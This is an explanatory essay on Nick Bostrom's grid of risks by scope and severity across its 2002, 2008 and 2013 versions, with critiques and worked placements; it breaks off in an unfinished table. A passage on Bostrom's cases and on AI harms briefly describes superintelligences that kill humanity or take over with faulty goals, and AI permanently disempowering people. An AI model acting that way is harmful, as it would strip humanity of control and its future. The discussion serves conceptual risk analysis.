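# Bostrom's grid of risks by scope and severity, and where existential risk sits on it

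## The grid and how it changed between 2002 and 2013

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's grid sorts risks by how bad they would be if they happened. It has two axes, scope and severity. Scope is how many people a risk affects, from one person up to all future generations. Severity is how badly it affects them, from barely noticeable harm to death or a ruined life. Genocide ranks higher than car theft on both axes because it affects a whole people, who do not recover, rather than one person who does. Bostrom puts existential risk in the corner where scope and severity are both greatest. Existential risk is roughly the risk that humanity dies out early, or survives but permanently loses most of the good future it could have had.

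The grid has three published versions, from 2002, 2008 and 2013, each with more cells than the one before. The labels also change, and at least two of them change meaning, so a phrase such as "trans-generational risk" is hard to interpret without knowing which version the writer had in mind.

None of the versions shows how likely a risk is, so an asteroid strike that would kill everyone belongs in the existential-risk corner even if the chance of one this century is tiny. Bostrom treats probability as a third dimension, by which he means a judgement based on the evidence available now. In *A New Typology of Risks*, the philosopher Torres (2015) traces the scheme to the familiar idea that a risk is the probability of an event multiplied by its consequences. On that reading, the grid covers only the consequences and divides them into scope and severity.

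### 2002: six cells

The first version is small. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, uses three levels of scope (personal, local and global) and two levels of what he then called "intensity" (endurable and terminal). That makes six cells, and he fills five of them with an example:

- At the personal level, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal car crash is terminal. (The text that Bostrom published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* has simply "Death" in place of the crash.)
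- At the local level, a recession in one country is endurable and genocide is terminal.
- At the global level, thinning of the ozone layer is endurable. The terminal cell holds only an X, and the X stands for existential risk.

An endurable risk can do enormous damage, but people either recover from it or find ways of coping. A terminal risk kills its targets or irreversibly cripples them, so that they lose most of their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples of terminal outcomes include death, permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence for a person, and annihilation and permanent enslavement for a people.

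Bostrom uses "endurable" in a technical sense that includes some terrible events. He classes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as endurable global risks because humanity could eventually recover from either. He adds that both could still be terminal, at the local level, for persecuted ethnic groups. The same event can therefore fall in different cells, depending on whose losses one counts.

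In the 2002 grid, a global risk is one that affects the whole of humankind "(and our successors)". This definition puts people not yet born on the same level as everyone now alive, so the scope axis cannot separate a disaster for the present population from a disaster for all time, which explains much of how the grid later changed. The severity axis separates them instead, through the requirement that terminal harm be irreversible.

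Alongside the grid, Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where the adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Potential here means the good future that humanity, or whatever succeeds it, could still reach. Under the second condition, a risk can be existential without killing anybody.

### 2008: twelve cells, and a wider class of catastrophe

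The grid next appeared in the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), a collection of essays that Bostrom edited with Milan Cirkovic. The book covered large disasters in general, with existential ones as a special case, so the two editors expanded the grid. They added a column on the left for "imperceptible" harm, which people barely notice, and a row at the top for "trans-generational" scope. A trans-generational risk affects the current world population and also "all generations that could come to exist in the future".

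The grid now had twelve cells, in three columns and four rows. The examples in the new imperceptible column are the loss of one hair (personal), congestion from one extra vehicle (local) and global warming by 0.001 °C (global). Spanish flu replaced the ozone layer as the example of a global, endurable risk. Ageing went into the global, terminal cell with a question mark and has remained a disputed entry. Existential risk moved up a row, to the trans-generational, terminal corner.

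On the 2002 grid, a global risk was one that affected the whole of humankind. The 2008 grid had a looser definition, "a large part of the human population", and a separate row for future generations. A disaster could therefore be global and terminal without being existential, which was impossible on the first grid.

Bostrom and Cirkovic then shaded the four cells in the upper right of the grid, which cover risks that are global or trans-generational in scope and endurable or terminal in intensity. They call these global catastrophic risks, the worst of which are existential risks. Bostrom and Cirkovic concede that the term global catastrophic risk "lacks a sharp definition", and they offer rough figures instead.

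- A catastrophe that causes 10,000 deaths, or $10 billion of economic damage, is too small to count. Their example is a major earthquake.
- A catastrophe that causes 10 million deaths, or $10 trillion of economic loss, does count, even if some region of the world escapes unharmed. Their example is an influenza pandemic.
- They leave the range in between vague, and see no need for a precise cut-off at that stage.

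The upper figures of the vague range are a thousand times the lower ones. An event that killed a million people might or might not qualify.

These figures also conflict somewhat with the grid. Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past global catastrophes that meet the test of 10 million deaths includes the An Shi and Taiping rebellions and the famine of the Great Leap Forward, all in China, as well as the Nazi genocides. Yet genocide is the grid's own example of a *local* terminal risk, and the local row lies outside the shaded block. Apparently a large enough death toll can make a catastrophe global even if the deaths were confined to one region or to particular peoples. The 2008 text supports identifying global catastrophic risks either by death toll or by row, and the two methods sometimes give different results.

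The word "severity" can also mislead readers, because its meaning changed between 2008 and 2013. In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic used it for scope, intensity and probability taken together, so a "severe" risk was one that was bad overall. In 2013, Bostrom used it only for the horizontal axis.

The wording of the definition changed slightly. An existential risk is now one that threatens to cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or to permanently and drastically reduce its *quality of life* compared with what would otherwise have been possible. That comparison keeps the idea of lost potential, though the definition no longer uses the word "potential". A footnote cites the 2002 paper, so the concept was evidently not meant to be new.

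### 2013: fifteen cells

The third version is the one in Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It has five levels of scope:

- **personal**: the harm falls on a single person;
- **local**: it falls on one region, or on one distinct group of people;
- **global**: it falls on everyone alive, or on a large share of them;
- **trans-generational**: it goes on for numerous generations;
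- **pan-generational**: it reaches all the generations still to come, or almost all of them.

The horizontal axis is now "severity", and it has three levels:

- **imperceptible**: barely noticeable;
- **endurable**: causing significant harm without completely ruining quality of life;
- **crushing**: causing death, or a permanent and drastic reduction of quality of life.

The full grid looks like this, with the widest scope at the top as in Bostrom's drawing.

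| Scope | Imperceptible | Endurable | Crushing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan-generational | One original Picasso painting destroyed | Destruction of cultural heritage | **X (existential risk)** |
| Trans-generational | Biodiversity reduced by one species of beetle | Dark age | Ageing |
| Global | Global warming by 0.01 °C | Thinning of the ozone layer | Ephemeral global tyranny |
| Local | Congestion from one extra vehicle | Recession in one country | Genocide |
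| Personal | Loss of one hair | Car is stolen | Fatal car crash |

The duration of the harm explains most of the entries in the upper rows. An ephemeral tyranny ends before many generations have lived under it, so it counts only as global. A dark age, which Bostrom called a "Global Dark Age" in the 2012 preprint, lasts for many generations and then ends. A burnt Picasso is lost to everyone who comes afterwards. The beetle is harder to explain, because the extinction of a species would seem to be just as permanent, yet it is a row lower. The entries are illustrations, so the definitions are the safer guide where the two seem to conflict.

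"Crushing" is a new name for "terminal", and its definition is almost identical to the one from 2008. The new name is arguably better because "terminal" suggests death, while the level has always included harms that people survive. The examples from 2002 included brain injuries and life sentences.

The change to "trans-generational" is more substantial. In 2008 the term meant all the generations that could come to exist and named the top row, but in 2013 it means numerous generations and names the second row. In effect, Bostrom renamed the top row "pan-generational" and used the old name for a new level below it. A reader who learned from the 2008 book that existential risks are trans-generational and terminal, and then looked up that position on the 2013 grid, would find ageing.

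This can mislead readers because the older version stayed in use. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) appeared two years after the revision but still presents the 2008 diagram as Bostrom's picture of the concept, with existential risk "transgenerational in scope and terminal in intensity". That description is correct for the 2008 grid but not for the 2013 one.

The new top row is also slightly less strict than the old one, since it covers risks that affect all *or almost all* future generations. A catastrophe three centuries from now would not affect the generations that lived before it, but it would affect nearly all future generations if humanity could otherwise have lasted for millions of years. Under the 2013 wording, it can still be pan-generational.

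The main differences between the versions fit in a small table.

| | 2002 | 2008 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word for how bad a risk is overall, probability included | magnitude | severity | seriousness |
| Word for how badly it affects people | intensity | intensity | severity |
| Number of cells | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| Position of existential risk | global, terminal | trans-generational, terminal | pan-generational, crushing |

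Existential risk mostly stayed in the same place as Bostrom expanded the grid around it, although the last row makes it look as if the risk kept getting worse. The 2002 category "global" already included humanity's successors, and later versions moved them to separate rows.

Still, the redesign did move some other risks. In 2002 Bostrom called the ten-year Reich *endurable* because humanity would recover, but in 2013 he put a similar case, a short-lived global tyranny, in the *crushing* column. This is probably because the axes had changed. On the first grid, intensity included the chance of later recovery. On the third, scope covers how many generations suffer, and severity covers how badly the people within that scope are affected, so a brief tyranny can be as crushing as a permanent one for those who live and die under it.

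Bostrom's 2013 figure still labels the wider category "global catastrophic risk". Under the 2008 rule (at least global in scope and at least endurable in severity), this category also grew, from four cells to six.

In 2013, Bostrom defined an existential risk as a threat that intelligent life from Earth will either suffer "premature extinction" or lose, drastically and for good, its potential for "desirable future development". This definition restores the reference to potential and adds the word "premature". Bostrom counts extinction as premature if it comes before technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation's capabilities in production and control over nature are close to the most that anyone could feasibly achieve. The paper divides existential risks into four classes, only one of which is human extinction.

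Bostrom also explains at more length whose extinction counts. He chose the phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" to cover more than *Homo sapiens*. If people evolved, or altered themselves with technology, until they were no longer the same biological species, that need not be a catastrophe, and he thinks it might be very desirable. Permanently preventing all such changes might itself be an existential catastrophe.

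The one real change between the two similarly worded definitions is whether an existential catastrophe has to be bad. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if the old pessimist view were true and it would be better never to exist, humanity's choosing to end itself should not count as an existential disaster. In 2013 he counted every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, including any that some theory of value would regard as relatively benign. He expected most cases to be bad, but badness was no longer part of the definition. This makes the category easier to apply, because two people can agree that an event would be an existential catastrophe without agreeing on what makes life worth living.

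### Beyond the edge: "cosmic" and "hellish"

In the 2008 and 2013 figures, a faint label at the end of each axis marks an optional level for conceivable risks more extreme than any in the main grid.

"Cosmic" scope lies above the top row. A risk has cosmic scope if it would wipe out or blight future human generations and also destroy the potential of our future light cone to produce intelligent or self-aware beings. Our future light cone is the part of the universe that anything starting from here and now could ever affect, since nothing travels faster than light. Bostrom does not give an example, but one of the physics disasters in his 2002 paper seems to fit. Some physicists had speculated that a particle accelerator might tip the vacuum of space into a lower energy state, creating a bubble of destruction that would spread at the speed of light. Bostrom noted that the best theories at the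 time appeared to rule this out.

"Hellish" severity lies to the right of crushing and covers states worse than death or nonexistence, which many theories of value allow for. Bostrom and Cirkovic mention permanent and extreme forms of slavery or mind control, and in 2013 Bostrom mentions horrible incurable diseases. He does not explore either outer level further.

The outer levels, cosmic scope and hellish severity, affect how one should read the X that marks existential risk. In 2013 Bostrom defines existential risks as those with *at least* pan-generational scope and *at least* crushing severity. If the outer levels are drawn in, the category therefore extends upwards and to the right from a single corner cell to include the cosmic and hellish cases. For example, a future in which all of humanity's descendants live in extreme slavery, with no prospect of release, would be hellish in severity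 and still an existential catastrophe.

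## How to place a risk on the grid

Bostrom offers definitions and examples but no step-by-step method for placing a new risk. A method follows fairly directly from the 2013 version, though:

1. Describe an outcome, not just a hazard. "Nuclear war" is a hazard. "A nuclear war that kills half of humanity, after which the survivors rebuild" is an outcome.
2. Ask whom the outcome would affect, both now and in later generations. The answer gives the row.
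3. Ask whether those people, taken as a group, could recover from the harm or cope with it. If they could, it is endurable (or imperceptible, if they would barely notice). If it would kill them or ruin their lives for good, it is crushing.
4. Read off the cell. Only a risk that is both pan-generational and crushing is existential.
5. If the risk seems to be existential, name which of Bostrom's four classes it falls under: human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realisation or subsequent ruination.
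6. Record the probability separately, as the best judgement on the evidence available now.

Severity is judged for the people within a risk's scope "taken as a group." The 1918 influenza killed tens of millions of people, and for them it was crushing, but Bostrom and Cirkovic put it in the endurable column, presumably because humanity as a whole survived it. To show the harm to the victims as well, one can add a second entry with a narrower scope.

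### Why the outcome comes first

A hazard's name is rarely enough to place it on the grid. Bostrom and Cirkovic give an example from a 2007 World Economic Forum report, which ranked global risks using the opinions of business leaders, economists and academics. One risk was chronic disease in the developed world, which the report defined partly as obesity, diabetes and heart disease becoming widespread, though by most standards they already were. Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that it might be impossible to tell, even with hindsight, whether this risk had come about, so it is hard to know what the experts' ratings meant.

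Even a well-defined hazard can have a wide range of possible outcomes. Bostrom and Cirkovic give earthquakes, plagues and wars as examples. They contrast these with particle accelerator accidents, where people may be either completely safe or doomed, with little in between. An all-or-nothing hazard like this fits in one cell of the grid, while a plague could fall in any of several.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a world of 8 billion people has a 10% chance this century of a major pandemic caused by an engineered virus. If the pandemic happens, it has one of three outcomes.

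| Outcome | Cell | Chance if the pandemic happens | Chance this century | Expected deaths (chance this century × deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million die and everyone else copes | Global, endurable | 95% | 9.5% | 1.9 million |
| 4 billion die and the survivors rebuild | Global, crushing | 4.9% | 0.49% | 19.6 million |
| Everyone dies | Pan-generational, crushing | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.8 million |

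One analyst could call this pandemic a global endurable risk, which would be right for about 95 such pandemics in every 100. Another could call the same pandemic an existential risk because it might kill everyone. Making three entries for it on the grid, each with its own probability, settles the disagreement.

The most likely outcome accounts for less than a tenth of the expected deaths here, so the cell where a hazard will probably land can be a poor guide to where most of the expected harm lies. Real plagues may behave similarly. Bostrom and Cirkovic report that wars and plagues seem to do most of their expected damage in very rare, very large events, whereas car accidents do theirs in many small ones. The extinction row looks small only because the last column leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born.

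### The four classes of existential risk

Naming a risk's class helps check whether it belongs in the corner cell, because each of Bostrom's four classes of existential risk has its own conditions. He defines all four in terms of technological maturity and uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life.

- **Human extinction**: humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
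- **Permanent stagnation**: humanity survives but never reaches maturity. Civilisation might collapse and never recover, or level off far below maturity, or go through cycles of collapse and recovery until humanity finally dies out.
- **Flawed realisation**: humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that achieves only a small part of the value that was possible, and nobody can feasibly put this right later. Either humanity never puts its technology to good use, or it does so at first but in a state that is bound to decay.
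- **Subsequent ruination**: humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

The 2002 paper sorts existential risks into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. The first three correspond roughly to extinction, stagnation and flawed realisation in the 2013 scheme, but whimpers do not match any single class. Bostrom's examples of whimpers in 2002 were destruction by a hostile alien civilisation and the slow erosion of human values by evolutionary competition. In 2013 he treated hostile aliens as a possible source of subsequent ruination, and that kind of competition as a route to flawed realisation.

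The check matters most for claims about collapse. In 2013, Bostrom starts from the view that people would eventually rebuild civilisation even after a complete collapse. Anyone who calls a collapse permanent therefore has to explain what would prevent recovery. He suggests a few possible causes, such as the loss of a critical resource, or a discovery that lets tiny groups bring down civilisation and that can't be erased from human knowledge. Endless cycles of collapse are harder still to justify, because their cause would have to topple civilisation every time without killing everyone until the very end. It would also have to keep working despite whatever each new civilisation learned from the last one.

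Whether humanity has gone extinct or stagnated is a question of fact, at least in principle. Identifying flawed realisation or subsequent ruination also requires a judgement about what is valuable, so two people could agree on every fact about a future and still disagree about whether it belongs in the grid's existential-risk corner. Bostrom thinks most people would agree in some cases, such as a small population that lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem and never uses its great technological powers.

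Bostrom includes subsequent ruination mainly for completeness, since people today can do little about what happens after humanity reaches maturity except help it get there in good shape. If humanity realises a reasonably large part of its potential and then dies out because the universe has run down, he calls that an existential success rather than an existential catastrophe.

### Recording the probability

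The probability that belongs beside an entry is subjective. Bostrom describes it as roughly the confidence an ideally reasonable observer would have, given the evidence available at the time. It can change with new evidence even if nothing in the outside world has changed.

Bostrom's best example is the first atomic bomb. Before the Trinity test in 1945, some of the bomb's builders worried that the explosion might "ignite" the atmosphere in a nuclear chain reaction that would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, the project's scientific leader, ordered a study. Bostrom suggests that the resulting report may be the first quantitative assessment of the risk of human extinction.

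Physicists now know that the bomb could not have ignited the atmosphere, but Bostrom calls the 1945 test the first man-made existential risk because people at the time could not be certain of that. On the grid, igniting the atmosphere is pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity, and its class is human extinction. This placement is the same now as it was in 1945, although the probability has fallen from small to effectively zero.

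The estimated probability of an asteroid impact also changes with new evidence. If a survey tracks large asteroids and finds none heading for Earth, the probability falls, even though the asteroids' paths haven't changed. If it finds one on a collision course, the probability rises sharply. It therefore makes sense to put a date beside each probability.

The estimate should also allow for mistakes by the people who made it. Bostrom and Cirkovic give the example of particle accelerators, where the physicists best able to judge whether an experiment is safe belong to a profession that wants it to go ahead. This is a reason not to treat a very small estimate as exact, though it doesn't justify dismissing the physicists' judgement.

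### Bostrom's own cases

Bostrom discussed most of the following cases in 2002, before the grid had its present rows, so some need translating.

**A conventional world war** is the easiest risk to place. It stays where it was in 2002, as global and endurable, with a separate local, crushing entry for any people that the war wiped out.

**A Nazi-style empire lasting a decade** is less simple, because Bostrom placed short-lived tyrannies differently in 2002 and 2013. The length of the regime may explain the difference. Short of death, crushing harm has to be *permanent*, and most people would outlive a ten-year regime. On the 2013 definitions it therefore looks global and endurable for humanity, and local and crushing for the groups it persecuted. If it lasted eighty years, most of its subjects would die under it, and global and crushing would be the better entry. (A tyranny that might or might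 not end is a harder problem.)

A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan is not an existential risk in Bostrom's view, because it would not permanently destroy humanity's potential. He says it might be terminal for the cities that were hit, which makes it local and crushing. This placement covers only the direct effects. Bostrom and Cirkovic note that nuclear war can also throw soot into the atmosphere and cool the climate. If the exchange caused crop failures around the world, it would need a global entry too, and the column would depend on how many people starved.

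**All-out nuclear war** needs at least three entries. If it killed most people and the survivors rebuilt fairly soon, it would be global and crushing. If it killed everyone, it would be a case of human extinction. If some people survived but never regained a modern civilisation, it would be permanent stagnation. (Derek Parfit's comparison between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone is a comparison between two of these entries, provided the remaining 1% recover.)

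In 2002 Bostrom thought it not completely certain that civilisation would recover from an all-out nuclear war, partly because people may already have used up the most accessible resources. In 2013 he placed more of the burden of proof on those who doubt recovery. Either way, he counts such a war as an existential risk because nobody can be sure that it wouldn't wipe out humanity, which is compatible with thinking that it probably wouldn't.

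The probability of an event is easy to mistake for the probability of a particular outcome of that event. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union at between one in three and even. To get a figure for the corner cell, one would have to multiply his estimate by the chance that such a war would cause extinction or permanent collapse. If that chance were 1 in 100, a made-up number, Kennedy's range would become 1 in 300 to 1 in 200.

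A badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than people, with the wrong goals) appears twice in the 2002 paper. Under extinction, Bostrom imagines someone asking the machine to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The shrieks, the forerunners of flawed realisation, also include a superintelligence that takes over and pursues faulty goals.

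Bostrom's 2013 definitions make it hard to choose between human extinction and flawed realisation when a superintelligence kills every human being. He uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and "intelligent" to mean capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. A superintelligence built on Earth would presumably qualify, so humanity in this sense would survive if the machine killed every human and then reached technological maturity. The right class would be flawed realisation, even with no human left alive, assuming that the machine did almost nothing of value with its future. If the machine broke down before reaching maturity, the right class would be human extinction.

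A superintelligence might instead permanently hold humanity back. In a footnote to the 2002 paper, Bostrom suggests that this would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity itself. The risk belongs in the same cell whichever class it falls under, since all of these outcomes are pan-generational and crushing.

**A rich future run by machines without consciousness** is Bostrom's own example of flawed realisation, from 2013. Machines replace people and build a wealthy, capable civilisation, but they have no experiences, so there is arguably nobody there to enjoy it. It is awkward to ask how badly this outcome affects people when none are left. This future belongs in the existential-risk corner of the grid because potential is permanently lost. Placing it there also depends on the moral judgement that a future without consciousness is worth little, and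 on the factual judgement, which may be just as hard to make, that the machines really lack it.

### The grid applied to AI harms

The grid has also found its way into teaching material on AI. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, reproduce the 2013 diagram in a chapter of the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook on AI safety. Their discussion, however, sorts harms from AI into three levels rather than fifteen cells:

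- Individual and local risks include crashes of self-driving cars, biased hiring and lending algorithms, and failures that disrupt a city's traffic or cut off a region's power.
- Catastrophic risks affect roughly 10% of the world's population and are geographically widespread, but humanity can eventually recover. Examples include mass unemployment that destabilises whole economies, and surveillance that gives authoritarian governments control over hundreds of millions of people.
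- Existential risks include human extinction, the permanent disempowerment of humanity by AI systems, and a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

This is simpler to use than the full grid, but it merges scope and severity into a single scale, which causes problems at the middle level. One of Grey and Segerie's catastrophic examples is a cyberattack that cripples a nation's financial systems. On Bostrom's grid this would usually be local and endurable, like a recession in one country. It would rarely meet the 10% test either, because only India and China have that large a share of the world's people. A dark age that lasts for many generations and then ends also has no obvious level. It might count as "catastrophic", but that would group it with disasters that are over in a few years.

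Grey and Segerie also describe an "ikigai risk", named after the Japanese word for a purpose in life. AI becomes better than people at everything meaningful, and people live on in safety and comfort but without a sense of purpose. If this lasted for all future generations, its scope would be pan-generational, but its severity is open to dispute. Someone who thinks comfortable people would find new purposes would call it endurable, while someone who thinks a life without purpose is ruined would call it crushing, and therefore existential.

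The chapter reproduces a second chart that draws threats as ovals rather than points, from a 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risk by the research organisation RAND. An oval can show that a hazard has a range of possible outcomes, but not how likely each outcome is.

### Testing two thresholds on the 1918 influenza

Grey and Segerie's threshold for a catastrophe is a tenth of the population, which today is more than 800 million people. This is far higher than Bostrom and Cirkovic's 2008 threshold, under which 10 million deaths were enough. Grey and Segerie also count people "affected" rather than deaths, and do not specify how badly affected they must be.

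The 1918 influenza is a good test because both works cite it as an example of a catastrophe. Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) puts the world's population then at about 1.83 billion, so the 10% line is 183 million people. It also collects death estimates from Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, Patterson and Pyle, and Johnson and Mueller. Johnson and Mueller estimated 50 million deaths but thought the true number might be as high as 100 million.

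| Estimate | Deaths | Share of world population | Over 10 million deaths? | Over 10% of population? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreeuwenberg and colleagues | 17.4 million | 0.95% | Yes | No |
| Patterson and Pyle | 24.7–39.3 million | 1.3–2.1% | Yes | No |
| Johnson and Mueller | 50 million | 2.7% | Yes | No |
| Johnson and Mueller, upper figure | 100 million | 5.5% | Yes | No |

These numbers are uncertain. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, found that estimates based on Japan's vital records gave a death rate below 1%, while population counts implied a loss of more than 3.6%. But even the highest global figure would have to nearly double before deaths alone reached the 10% line.

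The result reverses if "affected" means ill. *Pathogenesis of the 1918 Pandemic Influenza Virus* puts the number of people with clinical illness at about 500 million, or roughly 30% of the world. Humphreys (2018), in *The influenza of 1918*, puts it at a third and adds that the virus infected nearly everyone alive. On this reading the pandemic passes easily, but so would the common cold. Excluding the cold requires specifying how badly people must be affected, which is what the severity axis measures.

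Using a fixed number of deaths as the threshold has a different weakness, because that number becomes a smaller share of humanity as the population grows. Ten million people were about 0.55% of humanity in 1918 and are about 0.12% today.

Placing the 1918 pandemic on the grid requires neither threshold. It reached nearly every part of the world, so it was global. Most people who fell ill recovered, and the world's population was growing by around 13 million a year, fast enough to make up 50 million deaths in about four years. That supports its 2008 placement as global and endurable.

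## Cases the grid misplaces, and proposed repairs

The 1918 influenza is easy to place on the grid because it spread almost everywhere and ended within a few years. A harm that stays local but never ends is much harder to place.

### Narrow harms that last

Torres argues that the scope axis mixes space with time. The personal, local and global rows describe how widely a harm spreads among the people alive at one moment, while the rows above them also describe how long it lasts. Torres's example is a harmful but survivable mutation in the germline, the cells that pass genes on to children. It affects one person today but could affect thousands of descendants over the centuries. The grid has no cell for a harm that is both this narrow and indefinitely long-lasting.

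The same thing happens with places. The grid puts the bombing of Hiroshima in the same row as Superstorm Sandy, which hit New York in 2012, because both were local. But several generations have lived with the effects of the bombing, while Sandy's effects did not outlast a generation.

Ageing is hard to place for a related reason. It kills individuals everywhere, but the population survives because people have children. The 2002 grid had no room for ageing because its only global, terminal cell was for existential risk. Torres suspects that this is why Bostrom enlarged the grid. In 2008, Bostrom and Cirkovic put ageing in the global, terminal cell, which existential risk no longer occupied. Bostrom moved ageing to the trans-generational, crushing cell in 2013.

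The new cell makes sense if people will one day cure ageing, because ageing will then have harmed many generations but not almost all of them. If nobody ever finds a cure, ageing will kill people in every future generation. By the wording of the 2013 levels, that is pan-generational and crushing, which puts ageing in the existential-risk corner. Yet a long and flourishing future of mortal people is hardly an existential catastrophe. The grid misplaces ageing because "crushing" can describe what happens to each person or to the group. In 2002 Bostrom defined intensity by how badly each individual would fare, and ageing is crushing in that sense, although humanity as a whole has always endured it.

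Torres proposes repairing the grid by splitting scope into two axes, the number of people a harm affects at any one time and the number it affects over a period of time. Severity becomes the third axis. The examples below come from Torres's two articles.

| Spatial scope | Temporal scope | Severity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Generational | Endurable | Survivable skin cancer |
| Personal | Transgenerational | Endurable | Survivable inherited mutation |
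| Local | Generational | Endurable | Superstorm Sandy |
| Local | Transgenerational | Endurable | Bombing of Hiroshima |
| Global | Generational | Endurable | Volcanic winter of 6 to 10 years after the Toba eruption |
| Global | Generational | Terminal | Ageing |
| Global | Transgenerational | Endurable | Permanent, oppressive world regime |
| Global | Transgenerational | Terminal | Physics disaster that kills everyone |

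This gives the mutation and ageing sensible places. It is weaker on duration. "Generational" means lasting one or a few generations and "transgenerational" means roughly permanent, so a dark age that lasts thirty generations and then ends fits neither. Bostrom's 2013 grid has a level for it, but Torres sets the 2013 change aside in a footnote. The obvious compromise is to keep Torres's separate time axis and give it three levels: a few generations, many, and almost all.

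The 2013 grid still has only one scope axis for both space and time, and its top two rows are for harms to humanity at large. If rising seas covered the Maldives for good, the loss would be permanent but local, so it would share a row with a recession in one country. This matters little for picking out existential risks, which are extreme in both space and time, but it does matter for classifying other risks.

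### "Terminal" and "imperceptible"

Torres also objects to two labels on the severity axis. One is "terminal", which sounds like the opposite of "endurable" even though the level it names includes harms that people survive.

Torres would reserve "terminal" for death and extinction. That makes the column easy to apply, but it moves permanent enslavement into the endurable column, alongside a survivable case of skin cancer. It also means that existential risks no longer all sit in one corner of the grid. Every global, transgenerational, terminal risk is still existential, but so are some endurable ones, such as a terrible world regime that nobody can ever remove, and identifying those takes judgement. Torres thinks both kinds may deserve to be called existential because humanity can't recover from either, or learn from it and do better next time.

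Bostrom's new label, "crushing", removes the misleading word while disrupting the grid less, because existential risk keeps its single corner. It doesn't answer Torres's complaint about redundancy. In 2008 "trans-generational" already meant affecting all future generations, so Torres thinks the word "permanently" in the definition of "terminal" adds nothing. That conclusion seems hasty, because a harm can affect every generation without lasting for anyone's whole life. If every future generation went through one hungry year and then lived well, the harm would affect all of them but wouldn't be permanent for any survivor.

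Torres argues that an "imperceptible", or barely noticeable, harm is just a very mild endurable one, and that listing them side by side is like calling a kitchen a "small house". That fits the everyday meaning of "endurable", but Bostrom and Cirkovic define an endurable harm as a *significant* one, which keeps the two columns separate. The 2013 grid has both columns, and the dispute matters little.

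### Whose extinction counts?

A more serious disagreement is about who has to die out for an existential catastrophe to occur. The simplest answer is *Homo sapiens*. Torres quotes a definition of this kind from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and then offers a counterexample, the problem of "good extinction". In it, natural selection turns people over millions of years into a new species that is wiser, healthier and kinder. *Homo sapiens* no longer exists, so the simple definition counts this as an existential catastrophe, although nothing bad has happened to anyone.

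Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" avoids this result. He chose it because biologists separate species by criteria such as whether two populations can interbreed, and he sees no reason to think that such criteria track what is valuable. Torres thinks the definition leaves open whether intelligent life would have survived if a volcanic winter killed every human but spared the chimpanzees. Bostrom's 2013 notes suggest that it would not have, since he requires a capacity for science and cumulative culture.

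Torres's "bad extinction" is a harder case for Bostrom. In this scenario, someone uploads a religious extremist's mind to a computer. The upload copies itself, and the copies improve themselves until they are far more intelligent than any human. They destroy humanity, then settle the cosmos and live happily. Intelligent life from Earth has survived and, by some standards, has fulfilled its potential, so no existential catastrophe has occurred on Bostrom's definition. Yet Torres points out that Bostrom himself treats this sort of takeover as an existential risk.

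Bostrom could reply that a future run by fanatics would contain little of value and so be a flawed realisation. Torres tries to block that reply by stipulating that the successors flourish. Another response is to accept the result, and the philosopher Greaves (2023) comes close to this in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. She argues that, from an impartial point of view, humans matter so much because they combine intelligence with an unusually high capacity for well-being. If other beings with both qualities replaced them, that need not be a catastrophe. She would add the word "sentient" to Bostrom's phrase. The grid makes this conclusion a little easier to accept, because killing everyone alive still counts as global and crushing, whatever the killers go on to do.

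Torres proposes instead to define the victims as "our current population or any future population that we care about". This gives the intended answer in both stories, but only because the definition already assumes it. People who disagree about which successors would be worth having will also disagree about which risks are existential, and the definition gives them no way to settle the disagreement. Torres offers it only as a starting point.

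Counting only the species also goes wrong in the other direction, because humans can survive when nearly everything people value about humanity has gone. The philosopher Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, gives three such cases:

- a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can't rebuild the population;
- a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason;
- every human being lives a wretched life.

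Bostrom's wider definition covers all three cases if the damage is permanent. The virus case would even count as extinction under it, because no *intelligent* life would remain, although billions of people might still be alive.

### A tyranny that might end

Existential catastrophes are supposed to be permanent, but nobody can observe permanence at the time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) illustrate this with two imaginary tyrannies in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*.

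Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a scenario in which a totalitarian regime takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. They think the worst damage came when the regime took power, long before the eruption. Bostrom's definition also places the existential catastrophe at the takeover, because that was when humanity permanently lost its potential. A definition that counted only extinction would place it at the eruption.

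The other tyranny leaves a slight chance of escape. It seems odd to call this takeover an existential catastrophe, because the loss wouldn't be permanent if people escaped. But denying it seems just as odd, because the reasons for preventing the takeover are the same as for the first tyranny.

Entering each outcome separately on the grid works for assessing a risk in advance, but it is less useful to someone living under the regime who wants to know whether the catastrophe has already happened.

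Cotton-Barratt and Ord solve this by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. To use invented numbers, suppose that the future of a free humanity has an expected value of 100, a future under the tyranny is worth 0, and the chance of escape is 5%.

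| Event | Expected value before | Expected value after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
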